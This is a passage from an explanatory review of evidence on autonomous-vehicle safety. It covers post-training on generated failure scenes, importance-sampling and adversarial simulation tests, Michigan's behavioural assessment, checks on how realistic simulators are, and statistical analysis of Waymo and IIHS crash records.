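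Such a factor depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If closed-loop success rises by a constant number of points each time the data double, the full method's gain of 15.2 points equals a factor of 34 at 3 points per doubling, 14 at 4 points, and about 6 at 6 points. If the curve really flattens out, no amount of ordinary data would be enough and the factor has no meaning.

The experiment also uses comparison data that nobody selected for difficulty. A company with a large archive could search it for more scenes like the 5,340 failures. The experiment doesn't show whether 30,000 generated frames are better than the same number of newly recorded rare ones. Generated frames are quicker to obtain. Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 for pre-training, although the 11 hours don't seem to include rebuilding the scenes.

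### Huawei's simulated tests

Huawei's driver-assistance system, ADS, is installed in over a million vehicles. Li and colleagues trained a new end-to-end model for it on about 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 cities. For post-training, they mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. They tested both versions in closed loop on the cars' onboard computer, feeding it simulated sensor data for about 20 seconds per scenario.

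| Test scenarios | Number | Event | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| | | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with the merging car | −45.5% |
| | | Short time to collision | −13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | −13.2% |
| | | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

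All six measures improved, even though this base model was much stronger than the one in the public experiment. Li and colleagues note that a far smaller share of its training scenes counted as failures, so the method still helped when there were fewer failures to correct. They also acknowledge that the diffusion model is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars, which fits the smaller gain for those road users.

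The number of collisions cannot be worked out from the percentages. A fall of 45.5% could mean that cut-in collisions went from 11 to 6, or from 88 to 48. For a fall from 11 to 6, the exact comparison of small counts described earlier gives a range of 0.17 to 1.6 for the ratio of the two collision rates. Because that range includes 1, it would not establish that the model had improved, whereas a fall from 88 to 48 would be clear evidence of improvement. In either case, more than half of the cut-in collisions and five-sixths of those with pedestrians and cyclists remained.

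The tests on common driving are the most useful evidence about forgetting, because collisions fell there too, but they can detect only damage that shows up fairly often. By the rule of three, even 10,986 scenarios with no new failures would be compatible with a rate of about one new failure in every 3,700. Collision counts also don't show whether the model now brakes unnecessarily. All these results depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real road.

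### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

Li and colleagues then put both models in a Huawei-equipped AITO M9 and drove about 200 km in Shanghai. They covered a 65 km route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day and a 70 km route of town and residential streets once at night. The post-trained model needed no disengagements, meaning the person supervising it never had to take over. The base model needed one, when a car in the next lane began to merge and the model tried to accelerate, forcing the other driver to abandon the lane change.

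The post-trained model later handled a similar cut-in without trouble by slowing early. The two encounters involved different cars on a live road, so they illustrate the intended change in behaviour but are not a controlled comparison.

The counts prove almost nothing about the rate of disengagements:

- With no disengagements in 200 km, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or one every 67 km.
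- With one disengagement in 200 km, the exact 95% interval for the base model runs from one every 36 km to one every 7,900 km.
- If the two models were equally good and one disengagement occurred in total, it would fall to the base model half the time. The result is as informative as one toss of a coin.

If the base model's true rate is one disengagement every 200 km, a model with the same rate would still complete 200 km without one 37% of the time. The post-trained model would have to drive 600 km without a disengagement to show that its rate was no higher. If its rate were half the base model's, it would need to drive about 2,500 km for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. Huawei could cover that distance in a few weeks with one car.

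Observing crashes would take far more driving. At the rate for American drivers given earlier, one police-reported crash occurs about every 850,000 km, over 4,000 times the length of this test. The drive is still a sensible first check for a model about to leave the simulator, because it shows that the post-trained model works in a real car and that training on rendered images didn't cause any obvious breakdown.

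### Learning from near misses as well as crashes

World Engine's training data include both failures and near failures. Researchers led by the University of Michigan tested that combination more directly in a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*. According to Michigan Engineering's account of the work, *Self-driving cars*, they trained a driving algorithm in simulation on both crashes and near misses, then tested it at Mcity, the university's test track, and found that its safety performance improved by 90%.

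The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give a baseline. Its text says 90%, while a picture caption says "up to 90%". *Self-driving cars*, a shorter summary from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, repeats the number without a baseline. A 90% improvement over the algorithm before any safety training would show that the training works, but showing that near misses made the difference would require a comparison with the same algorithm trained on crashes alone.

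The number of events also affects how precisely a reduction can be estimated. If crashes on the track fell from 10 to 1 over equal amounts of testing, the reduction would be 90%, but its 95% interval would run from 30% to over 99%.

There are good reasons to expect near misses to help. Henry Liu, who took part in the research and co-wrote the curse-of-rarity paper, told Michigan Engineering that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. As calculated earlier, using such common events could greatly reduce the number of examples needed, if they carry the same information as crashes. A controlled comparison at Mcity could test whether they do.

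Near misses also show what would have prevented a crash. Suppose a model braked late in 30 of 35 crashes. The crashes alone don't show whether braking late made a difference. If the model braked late in only half of the near misses, late braking looks dangerous. If it braked late in the same proportion of near misses as crashes, the timing probably made little difference.

The same problem limits what a model can learn from recordings of bad driving. Imitating them directly would teach the model to repeat the mistakes, so most driving models learn only from good examples. Developers can penalise the recorded action, but this gives the model little guidance. If a planner chooses among 1,000 equally likely paths and a recording rules out one, the probability of each remaining path rises only from 0.1% to 0.1001%. A simulator provides more guidance because the model can try several responses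 to the same cut-in and compare their rewards.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes a way to generate near misses by training two models together. One drives the car, and the other drives a nearby vehicle and is rewarded for causing near misses. Rewarding it for every crash could teach it to cause crashes that nobody could avoid. The second model drives more aggressively as training proceeds. The paper reports that this framework improved the first model significantly and produced scenes closer to near misses than other training strategies did. The tests were run in simulation with few kinds of road users, and the paper proposes adding more, among other improvements.

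### The seesaw problem

Liu calls the main difficulty with repeated fixes the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure, generate variations of it and train the model until the failure disappears. Later, another side of the same problem appears, or, in his words, "completely new problems that have never appeared before". The Michigan researchers kept the network's design and changed its training data, because designing a new network for every such problem would take too much time and money.

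World Engine's results show the trade-off. Synthetic replays raised success in rare scenes by 13.5 points and lowered the score in common ones by 3. Adding generated traffic to the simulated drives raised success by 11 points but reduced progress by 9. Even the full method's gain of about 44 scenes is a net figure. It could be 44 failures fixed and none added, or 60 fixed and 16 added. A developer would need the results for each scene to know which.

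An invented example shows how the problem can limit progress. Suppose a model fails in 100 known situations, and each round of post-training fixes half of its current failures but adds 20 new ones. The total falls to 70, then 55, then about 48, but never drops below 40. But if fixed failures never returned, a test on only the original 100 situations would show 50 failures after the first round, 25 after the second and about 12 after the third. To notice that progress had stalled, the developer would have to search for new failures after every round.

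World Engine could do that search automatically by running its first step again on the improved model. When Li and colleagues tried several rounds with the 58-million-parameter model, its driving tended to become unstable. They suspect the model is too small to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it learned before. They used only one round for their reported results and leave open whether larger models or stronger penalties would make repeated rounds safe.

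## Accelerated testing in simulation and on test tracks

Each round of post-training produces a new model with an unknown failure rate, and by the RAND calculation it can take hundreds of millions of miles to show that the rate is low. A simulator covers those miles cheaply, but nearly all of them are still uneventful. Accelerated testing makes dangerous encounters far more common than on the road, then corrects the result for the difference.

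### Importance sampling

Let $x$ stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during one test, and $P(x)$ for the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling draws its tests from another distribution $q(x)$, in which dangerous behaviour is more common, and weights each result:

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x_i) = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

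Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that the other driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 lane changes, and that the tested car crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its crash rate is one in a million lane changes, so an ordinary simulation would need about 50 million of them to produce 50 crashes. A tester can instead make half of all simulated lane changes dangerous:

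1. A run of 1,000 lane changes now contains about 500 dangerous ones, and 50 of them end in a crash.
2. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002.
3. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million.

The 95% margin of error is just under 30% of the estimate, about the same as for the 50 million ordinary lane changes.

The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some chance to everything that could cause a crash, but a single test can still be far off. Suppose a software fault also makes the car crash in one of every million ordinary lane changes, so that the true rate is two in a million. The accelerated test contains only 500 ordinary lane changes, so it will almost always miss the fault and give an estimate of one in a million, half the true rate. About once in 2,000 repetitions, the fault will appear with a weight of 2 and the estimate will jump to 0.002, which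 brings the average over all repetitions up to the true rate.

### Why the weights become unstable

Real traffic involves many vehicles making decisions at many moments. The weight of a test is then a product with one factor for each decision:

$$W(x) = \prod_{t}\prod_{j} \frac{P(u_j(t)\mid s(t))}{q(u_j(t)\mid s(t))}$$

where $u_j(t)$ is the manoeuvre of vehicle $j$ at time $t$ and $s(t)$ contains the positions and speeds of all vehicles.

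Even small changes compound over many decisions. Suppose each vehicle has a 1% chance of braking sharply at each step, and a tester doubles it to 2%. For a single decision, the average squared weight, which determines the variance, rises only from 1 to 1.005. But ten vehicles that each make ten decisions a second make 1,000 decisions in ten seconds, and the average squared weight is then about 160. After a minute it is about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Nearly all tests have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the very rare tests with enormous weights.

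The remedy is to change only a few of the vehicles' actions. If a tester changes one vehicle's behaviour at three moments and leaves everything else natural, the weight is a product of three ratios, however long the drive, because every other factor equals 1. The tester still has to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous, when, and how often.

### Dense deep reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make part of that decision. Their simulated vehicles choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second, and most of these choices do not affect whether a crash follows. For example, if a car 100 m ahead in another lane speeds up slightly, the tested car is in no more danger.

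The researchers call a state uncritical if no available manoeuvre would change the expected outcome. In practice, they identify critical states with a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second. They delete the uncritical states from the training data and join the remaining ones, so that the reward at the end of a test passes directly to the decisions that affected the outcome. Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity uses the same filtering.

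In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and earned a reward for every crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, learned to cause crashes. Estimating a crash rate needs a different objective, because the network then has to produce crashes in useful proportions:

1. At each critical moment, a formula picks the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre.
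2. The network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles drive naturally.
3. When the test ends, the network receives the reward

$$r = -I(x)\,W_{\pi}(x)\,W_{b}(x)$$

where $W_\pi$ is the weight under the network in training and $W_b$ is the weight under the policy that collected the data.

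Maximising this reward is the same as minimising the variance of the estimated crash rate. Crashes with a large weight are more likely in natural traffic than in the test, and they bring the largest penalties. The network therefore learns to attack more often in the situations that lead to them.

The data come from a fixed policy that attacks with 1% probability at critical moments. If the network collected its own data, it could stop producing some kinds of crash and would then never be penalized for missing them. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

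The trained network does not bias the estimate, because every manoeuvre that can occur in natural traffic can still occur in the test, and its probability is known in both cases. A badly trained network would only make the test slower. However, "unbiased" here means that the estimate matches, on average, the result that simulated ordinary traffic would give, and that traffic may differ from traffic on a real road.

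On a 400 m stretch of two-lane motorway, the method needed 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. On 25 km trips, it needed 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million. The researchers also checked the motorway result against 234 million ordinary tests. At the crash rate they report, $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per test, those tests would have included only about 37 crashes, so the agreement between the two results rules out a large bias but not one of about 20%.

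### Track tests with virtual traffic

The same researchers then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving system Autoware, on two empty test tracks in Michigan. A simulator tracked the car's position, surrounded it with virtual vehicles, and sent their positions to the car by radio. The car physically braked and steered, but colliding with a virtual vehicle caused no damage.

The estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on a 4 km motorway loop and 117 on the urban track at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculate that testing in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, so the method was more than 100,000 times as fast. But they had simplified the traffic models, because the full models would have required around 10,000 laps. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions directly instead of detecting them. The track tests therefore show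 that the method works with a real vehicle, but they don't measure Autoware's crash rate in realistic traffic.

Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, gives a factor of one thousand in its headline and, in its text, a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which would be a factor of ten thousand. Both are within the paper's range of $10^3$ to $10^5$. These factors cover only the tests, not the work of building a traffic model and training the network on 500 processor cores.

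### Michigan's behavioural safety assessment

The Michigan group has since built the method into an open-source traffic simulator, *TeraSim*, and used the simulator in a proposed safety assessment for outside testers who can't inspect a car's software. The assessment has two parts. The Driver Licensing Test, renamed the Behavioral Competency Test in an October 2026 revision, puts the car through 14 predefined situations. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates the car's crash rate in continuous traffic.

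For each situation, Liu and colleagues generate cases of varying difficulty. For example, they took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake. In the hardest cases, it must brake harder than 99% of the recorded drivers did. The test leaves out cases that need almost no response and cases beyond anything the recorded drivers managed. The car repeats each case three times and fails the situation if it collides even once.

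Autoware.Universe, the newer version of Autoware, passed six situations in both the 2025 and the 2026 results, but not the same six:

| Situation | 2025: failed cases | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Following another car | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
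| Another car turns left across its path | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Turning left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Another car turns right into its path | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |
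| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Four of the 14 verdicts changed, and the researchers had changed the number of cases in three of those four situations, so a verdict may depend on which cases a tester generates. Some failures are also much worse than others. Autoware failed the left turn across traffic with about seven collisions in 273 runs, while it hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

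Liu and colleagues assign 95% confidence to each pass. They assume a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones, but they found an exception in their own crash-rate test. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then stopped permanently, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Autoware's developers have since fixed the fault.

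For the crash-rate test, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. The simulator multiplied the probability of dangerous behaviour by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere, and corrected for this with importance weights. This gave the rate of about three crashes per thousand miles given earlier. According to the 2025 version, the rate excludes laps on which Autoware got stuck. The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the rate includes no crashes caused by missing or misjudging an object. Many of the crashes happened because Autoware did not slow down for a driver who was clearly about to take its right of way, and reacted only once the other car was in its path.

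Liu and colleagues also tried the predefined situations on a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a real car can safely drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The researchers present these runs only as a demonstration that the test works on a commercial car.

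### Searches that only find failures

Many accelerated tests search for crashes without estimating how often they would occur. Adversarial scenario generation changes the behaviour of other road users until the tested car crashes. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning and penalises improbable behaviour, so the search tends towards the most likely crash it can find. Both methods give developers specific faults to fix and scenes to train on.

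The number of crashes such a search finds has no fixed relation to the number that would happen on the road. In one crash from the preliminary experiment by Feng and colleagues, three vehicles together boxed in the tested car. Suppose one driving model crashes only in that situation and another crashes whenever somebody runs a red light. A search might find both weaknesses within an hour, although the second model would crash far more often in real traffic.

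A search can still help to compare models. In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) trained a lead vehicle to get as close as possible to the car behind it without causing a collision. They expected a safer car to tolerate a more aggressive leader. They tested this on two versions of a standard car-following formula, with minimum gaps of 10 m and 20 m. As expected, the leader learned to brake harder in front of the version with the larger gap. This ranks the two versions correctly but doesn't give a crash rate for either.

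They discarded scenes with a time to collision below 0.2 seconds as unavoidable crashes, which is a crude limit. Their simulated car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a car closing at 10 m/s can't brake in time once the time to collision falls below about 0.8 seconds. The 0.2-second limit is correct only for a closing speed of 2.4 m/s.

### Excluding crashes nobody could avoid

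Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, deal with this problem by estimating whether any response could still prevent a collision. SaFeR controls one vehicle near the tested car and chooses its next movement twice a second:

1. A model trained on recorded traffic assigns a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate.
2. SaFeR keeps the 20 most probable combinations, so that the vehicle still moves roughly as a human driver would.
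3. A second network estimates whether the tested car could still escape after each of them.
4. SaFeR picks the combination that brings the two vehicles closest together while leaving an escape. If none leaves one, it picks the combination closest to being escapable.

The network in step 3 estimates the value

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 otherwise. The maximum finds the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum finds the driving policy $\pi$ for which that moment is least bad. If $V$ is positive, even the best driver would come within 0.3 m of the other vehicle. A merge 2 m ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s, the example used earlier for World Engine, should therefore have a positive value if there is no room to swerve. The network learns from 300,000 simulated interactions. Its training gives more weight to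 the best outcomes, because an average would include the mistakes of the planners that produced the data.

Cui and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, first with a car that repeated its recorded path and then with a planner that could react:

| Method | Collisions when the car can't react | Scenes the planner survives |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
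| SaFeR without the escape check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

A useful scene endangers a car that doesn't react but lets a good driver escape. Based on the percentages in the table, at least 62.6% of SaFeR's scenes meet both conditions, compared with at most 55% for any other method. On a second dataset, nuPlan, SaFeR's share is at least 55.8% and SAFE-SIM's is at most 61.5%, so SaFeR's advantage there is less certain.

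The share of scenes in which the planner avoids a collision is an imperfect measure of how many collisions are avoidable. Cui and colleagues describe most of ADV-BMT's collisions as theoretically unavoidable, but the planner's failures show only that this planner could not avoid them. The same planner also drove the tested car in a third of the interactions used to train SaFeR's escape check, so the check may partly have learned which situations that planner can escape, and testing with a different planner would be fairer.

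SaFeR can't estimate a crash rate either. It always picks the most dangerous acceptable movement and never the others, but importance sampling requires a nonzero chance of picking every movement that could lead to a crash.

### Whether simulated traffic matches the road

Importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the crash rate in the simulator, which is useful only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Human drivers in the Michigan simulator have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This close match is not independent evidence that the simulator is realistic, because Liu and colleagues fitted it to those records. Each simulated driver has some probability of briefly ignoring a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities until the simulated crashes resembled the recorded ones.

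A simulator can also match the real crash rate of human drivers because two errors cancel out. Suppose its drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as real drivers, but the drivers behind them are half as likely to crash when this happens. The human crash rate would be correct, but a tested car that crashes in a tenth of dangerous cut-ins would crash twice as often in the simulator as on the road, because it would face twice as many of them.

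The Leeds study described earlier avoided fitting to local crash records, but its learned traffic model produced far too many crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula had expected this, because the recordings used to train such models contain many near misses but almost no crashes. The model also works best for scenes of up to 20 seconds, so they had to assemble each simulated hour from 360 ten-second scenes. A tester who lets a driving system crash in such traffic relies on the part of the simulation with the least training data.

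*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) models the random variation in driving with a formula that makes extreme behaviour more likely than a bell curve does. Its simulations produced crash rates consistent with road statistics for both human-driven and automated vehicles, without being adjusted to match those statistics, while a bell-curve model produced too few crashes. But the simulated automated vehicles are statistical imitations of recorded Waymo cars, so this is evidence about the traffic model, not about tests of actual driving software.

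Other work compares the kinds of crash rather than their number. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator whose mix of crash types was closer to real statistics than that of competing generators. Its simulated drivers also mostly brake before impact, as real drivers do. These similarities make the individual scenes more believable, but a tester would still need to know how often each one occurs.

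Even a good match with recorded traffic can be hard to interpret. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that supposedly automatic calibration of motorway simulators depends on manual work that papers rarely document, such as choosing which parameters to adjust and within what limits. A simulator that an expert has tuned to one motorway may be less accurate on another. These calibration methods also aim to reproduce traffic flow and speeds, for which data are plentiful, whereas a safety test needs realistic examples of rare driving mistakes.

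### Whether rendered images match the road

An end-to-end model also needs realistic sensor data. The simplest check is to give a planner real and rendered images of the same scene and compare its plans. *DecoupleGS* (2026) did this with the planner UniAD, whose average path error was 0.76 m on real images. On images from four simulators, the error ranged from 0.82 m to 1.15 m. The least accurate simulator's images therefore added about 0.4 m of error, which a tester would wrongly attribute to the planner.

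In the best recent results, plans made from simulated images are closer to those made from real ones. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the two plans typically ended 0.15 m apart after four seconds, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. That is probably good enough to compare two planners in ordinary traffic, but the remaining 1% matters when testing for rare failures. The planner makes a new plan about every half second, so if the disagreements were evenly spread, one would occur about once a minute. A tester looking for one failure in a million decisions would have to show that the simulated images did not cause it.

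Rendering is least reliable when vehicles move in ways the cameras never recorded. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner against a car that cut in, a car that approached head-on and a car that stood still facing it. The results changed with the method used to render the other car, even though the car's movements stayed the same. Dangerous cut-ins often require the simulator to turn a car and show it from new angles. A car reconstructed from a few viewpoints can then have missing or distorted surfaces, and the planner may react to those flaws.

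Comparisons with real drives are rarer. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real road, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with images reconstructed from recordings. The reconstructed images brought the system's path closer to the one it took on the real road and made its steering steadier. This first result is promising, but three runs in each setting can't show whether the failure rates match.

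*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) predicts the internal features that the driving model would have computed from the next camera image, instead of generating the image itself, and passes them directly to the model's planning layers. This removes rendering errors and saves computation. But the image-processing layers no longer run on each new scene, so the test could easily miss a failure to recognise a fallen scooter.

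### Training and testing in the same simulator

All these errors become harder to notice if developers train and test a model in the same simulator. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, for example, every lane change takes exactly one second. A model trained there could learn to brake as if a merging car will always be fully in its lane a second later. The model would do well in that simulator but badly on a road where some drivers take five seconds and others abandon the lane change halfway. Importance sampling would not reveal the problem, because more tests only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's own crash rate.

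In the openpilot adaptation described earlier, about a fifth of the improvement in the training simulator did not carry over to the two other simulators. This share could be larger for a rare failure, because the model has fewer examples from which to learn which features of a scene matter.

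## Crash records of driverless fleets

The traffic and camera images that a fleet encounters on public roads are real, so observing it avoids the question of whether a simulator is realistic. Waymo has driven far enough, and published enough data, for a direct comparison with human drivers. Its record covers rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human driver in the car.

### Waymo's counts through June 2026

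In its September 2026 update, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It gives the percentage reduction in each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
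|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The intervals come from the exact Poisson distribution for Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as known. Chance can't explain the reductions, but an error in the human benchmark could make them too large or too small.

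### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then weights each part of a city in proportion to Waymo's mileage there, since crashes are more common in dense districts.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's record shows how often its own cars crash, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, the national rates were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles.

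For injury crashes, Waymo corrects the human estimate for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes in its comparisons of airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those two are probably biased slightly against its cars.

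The result also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected crashes. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice the true rate, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

Waymo also announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per avoided crash. "At least" is too strong, because the number of avoided crashes is an estimate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, that estimate would be 513.

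### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They removed duplicates and about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those on private land or with a person driving. They then judged from each crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

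Only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60–76% if the human rate is treated as known. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. The two analyses are only partly independent, since IIHS also relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

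IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the sample there was small. If five crashes were expected and five occurred, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% below the human rate to more than twice as high. Waymo's newer data include about 11 injury crashes in Austin, compared with 68 expected, so the early result there probably reflects chance more than a local problem.

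San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. In its 2025 release notes, Waymo argues that California police records miss many of these minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page for this reason, though it still offers the numbers for download. Los Angeles is also in California, so underreporting can't be the whole explanation unless it is much worse in San Francisco. Waymo's weighting by district may also contribute.

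### Which crashes became rarer

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. These are Waymo's results for the largest groups of injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
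| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

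*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types among all companies that report to NHTSA with the mix among human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, at 19–56% of the human share depending on the definitions.

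### What the averages show about rare events

Waymo's record is good evidence about common situations with rare outcomes. At the Michigan rate of one lane change ahead of the car every five miles, the fleet has encountered about 54 million such lane changes. Twelve lateral crashes, a group that includes most lane-change collisions, caused injuries. A Waymo car can also rear-end a vehicle that cuts in, but the IIHS results show that such crashes are rare too.

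Waymo argues that, at this scale, its cars regularly encounter difficult situations, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that their crash rate would be higher if they failed in many of these situations. This argument is sound for situations common enough to affect that rate.

The evidence is much weaker for a burning vehicle or an officer overruling a traffic light. If a car encounters some situation once every 10 million miles, the fleet has met it about 27 times. If every encounter had caused an injury crash, those 27 crashes would be only 15% of the 183, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. By the rule of three, even 27 encounters without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten.

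### Fatal crashes

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The expected number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes is probably somewhat higher, because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. With an average of 1.5 vehicles per fatal crash, three deaths in separate crashes would mean 4.5 involvements. However, the national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where the risks differ from those on city streets.

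The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, fall within the period of the September update. A count of two has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.2. If three were expected at the human rate, Waymo's fatal crash rate could be from 92% below the human rate to 2.4 times that rate.

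The 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore doesn't establish a similar reduction in fatal ones. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, and the three probably include both fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and its latest data have not changed that.

The RAND figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record without deaths. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 578 million miles to show that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The third crash on the newspaper's list, in Dallas in August 2026, raises the distance to about 711 million. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than four million miles a week. At four million a week, it would reach 711 million in the second half of 2028, but that distance would be enough only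 if nobody else died in a crash involving one of its cars.

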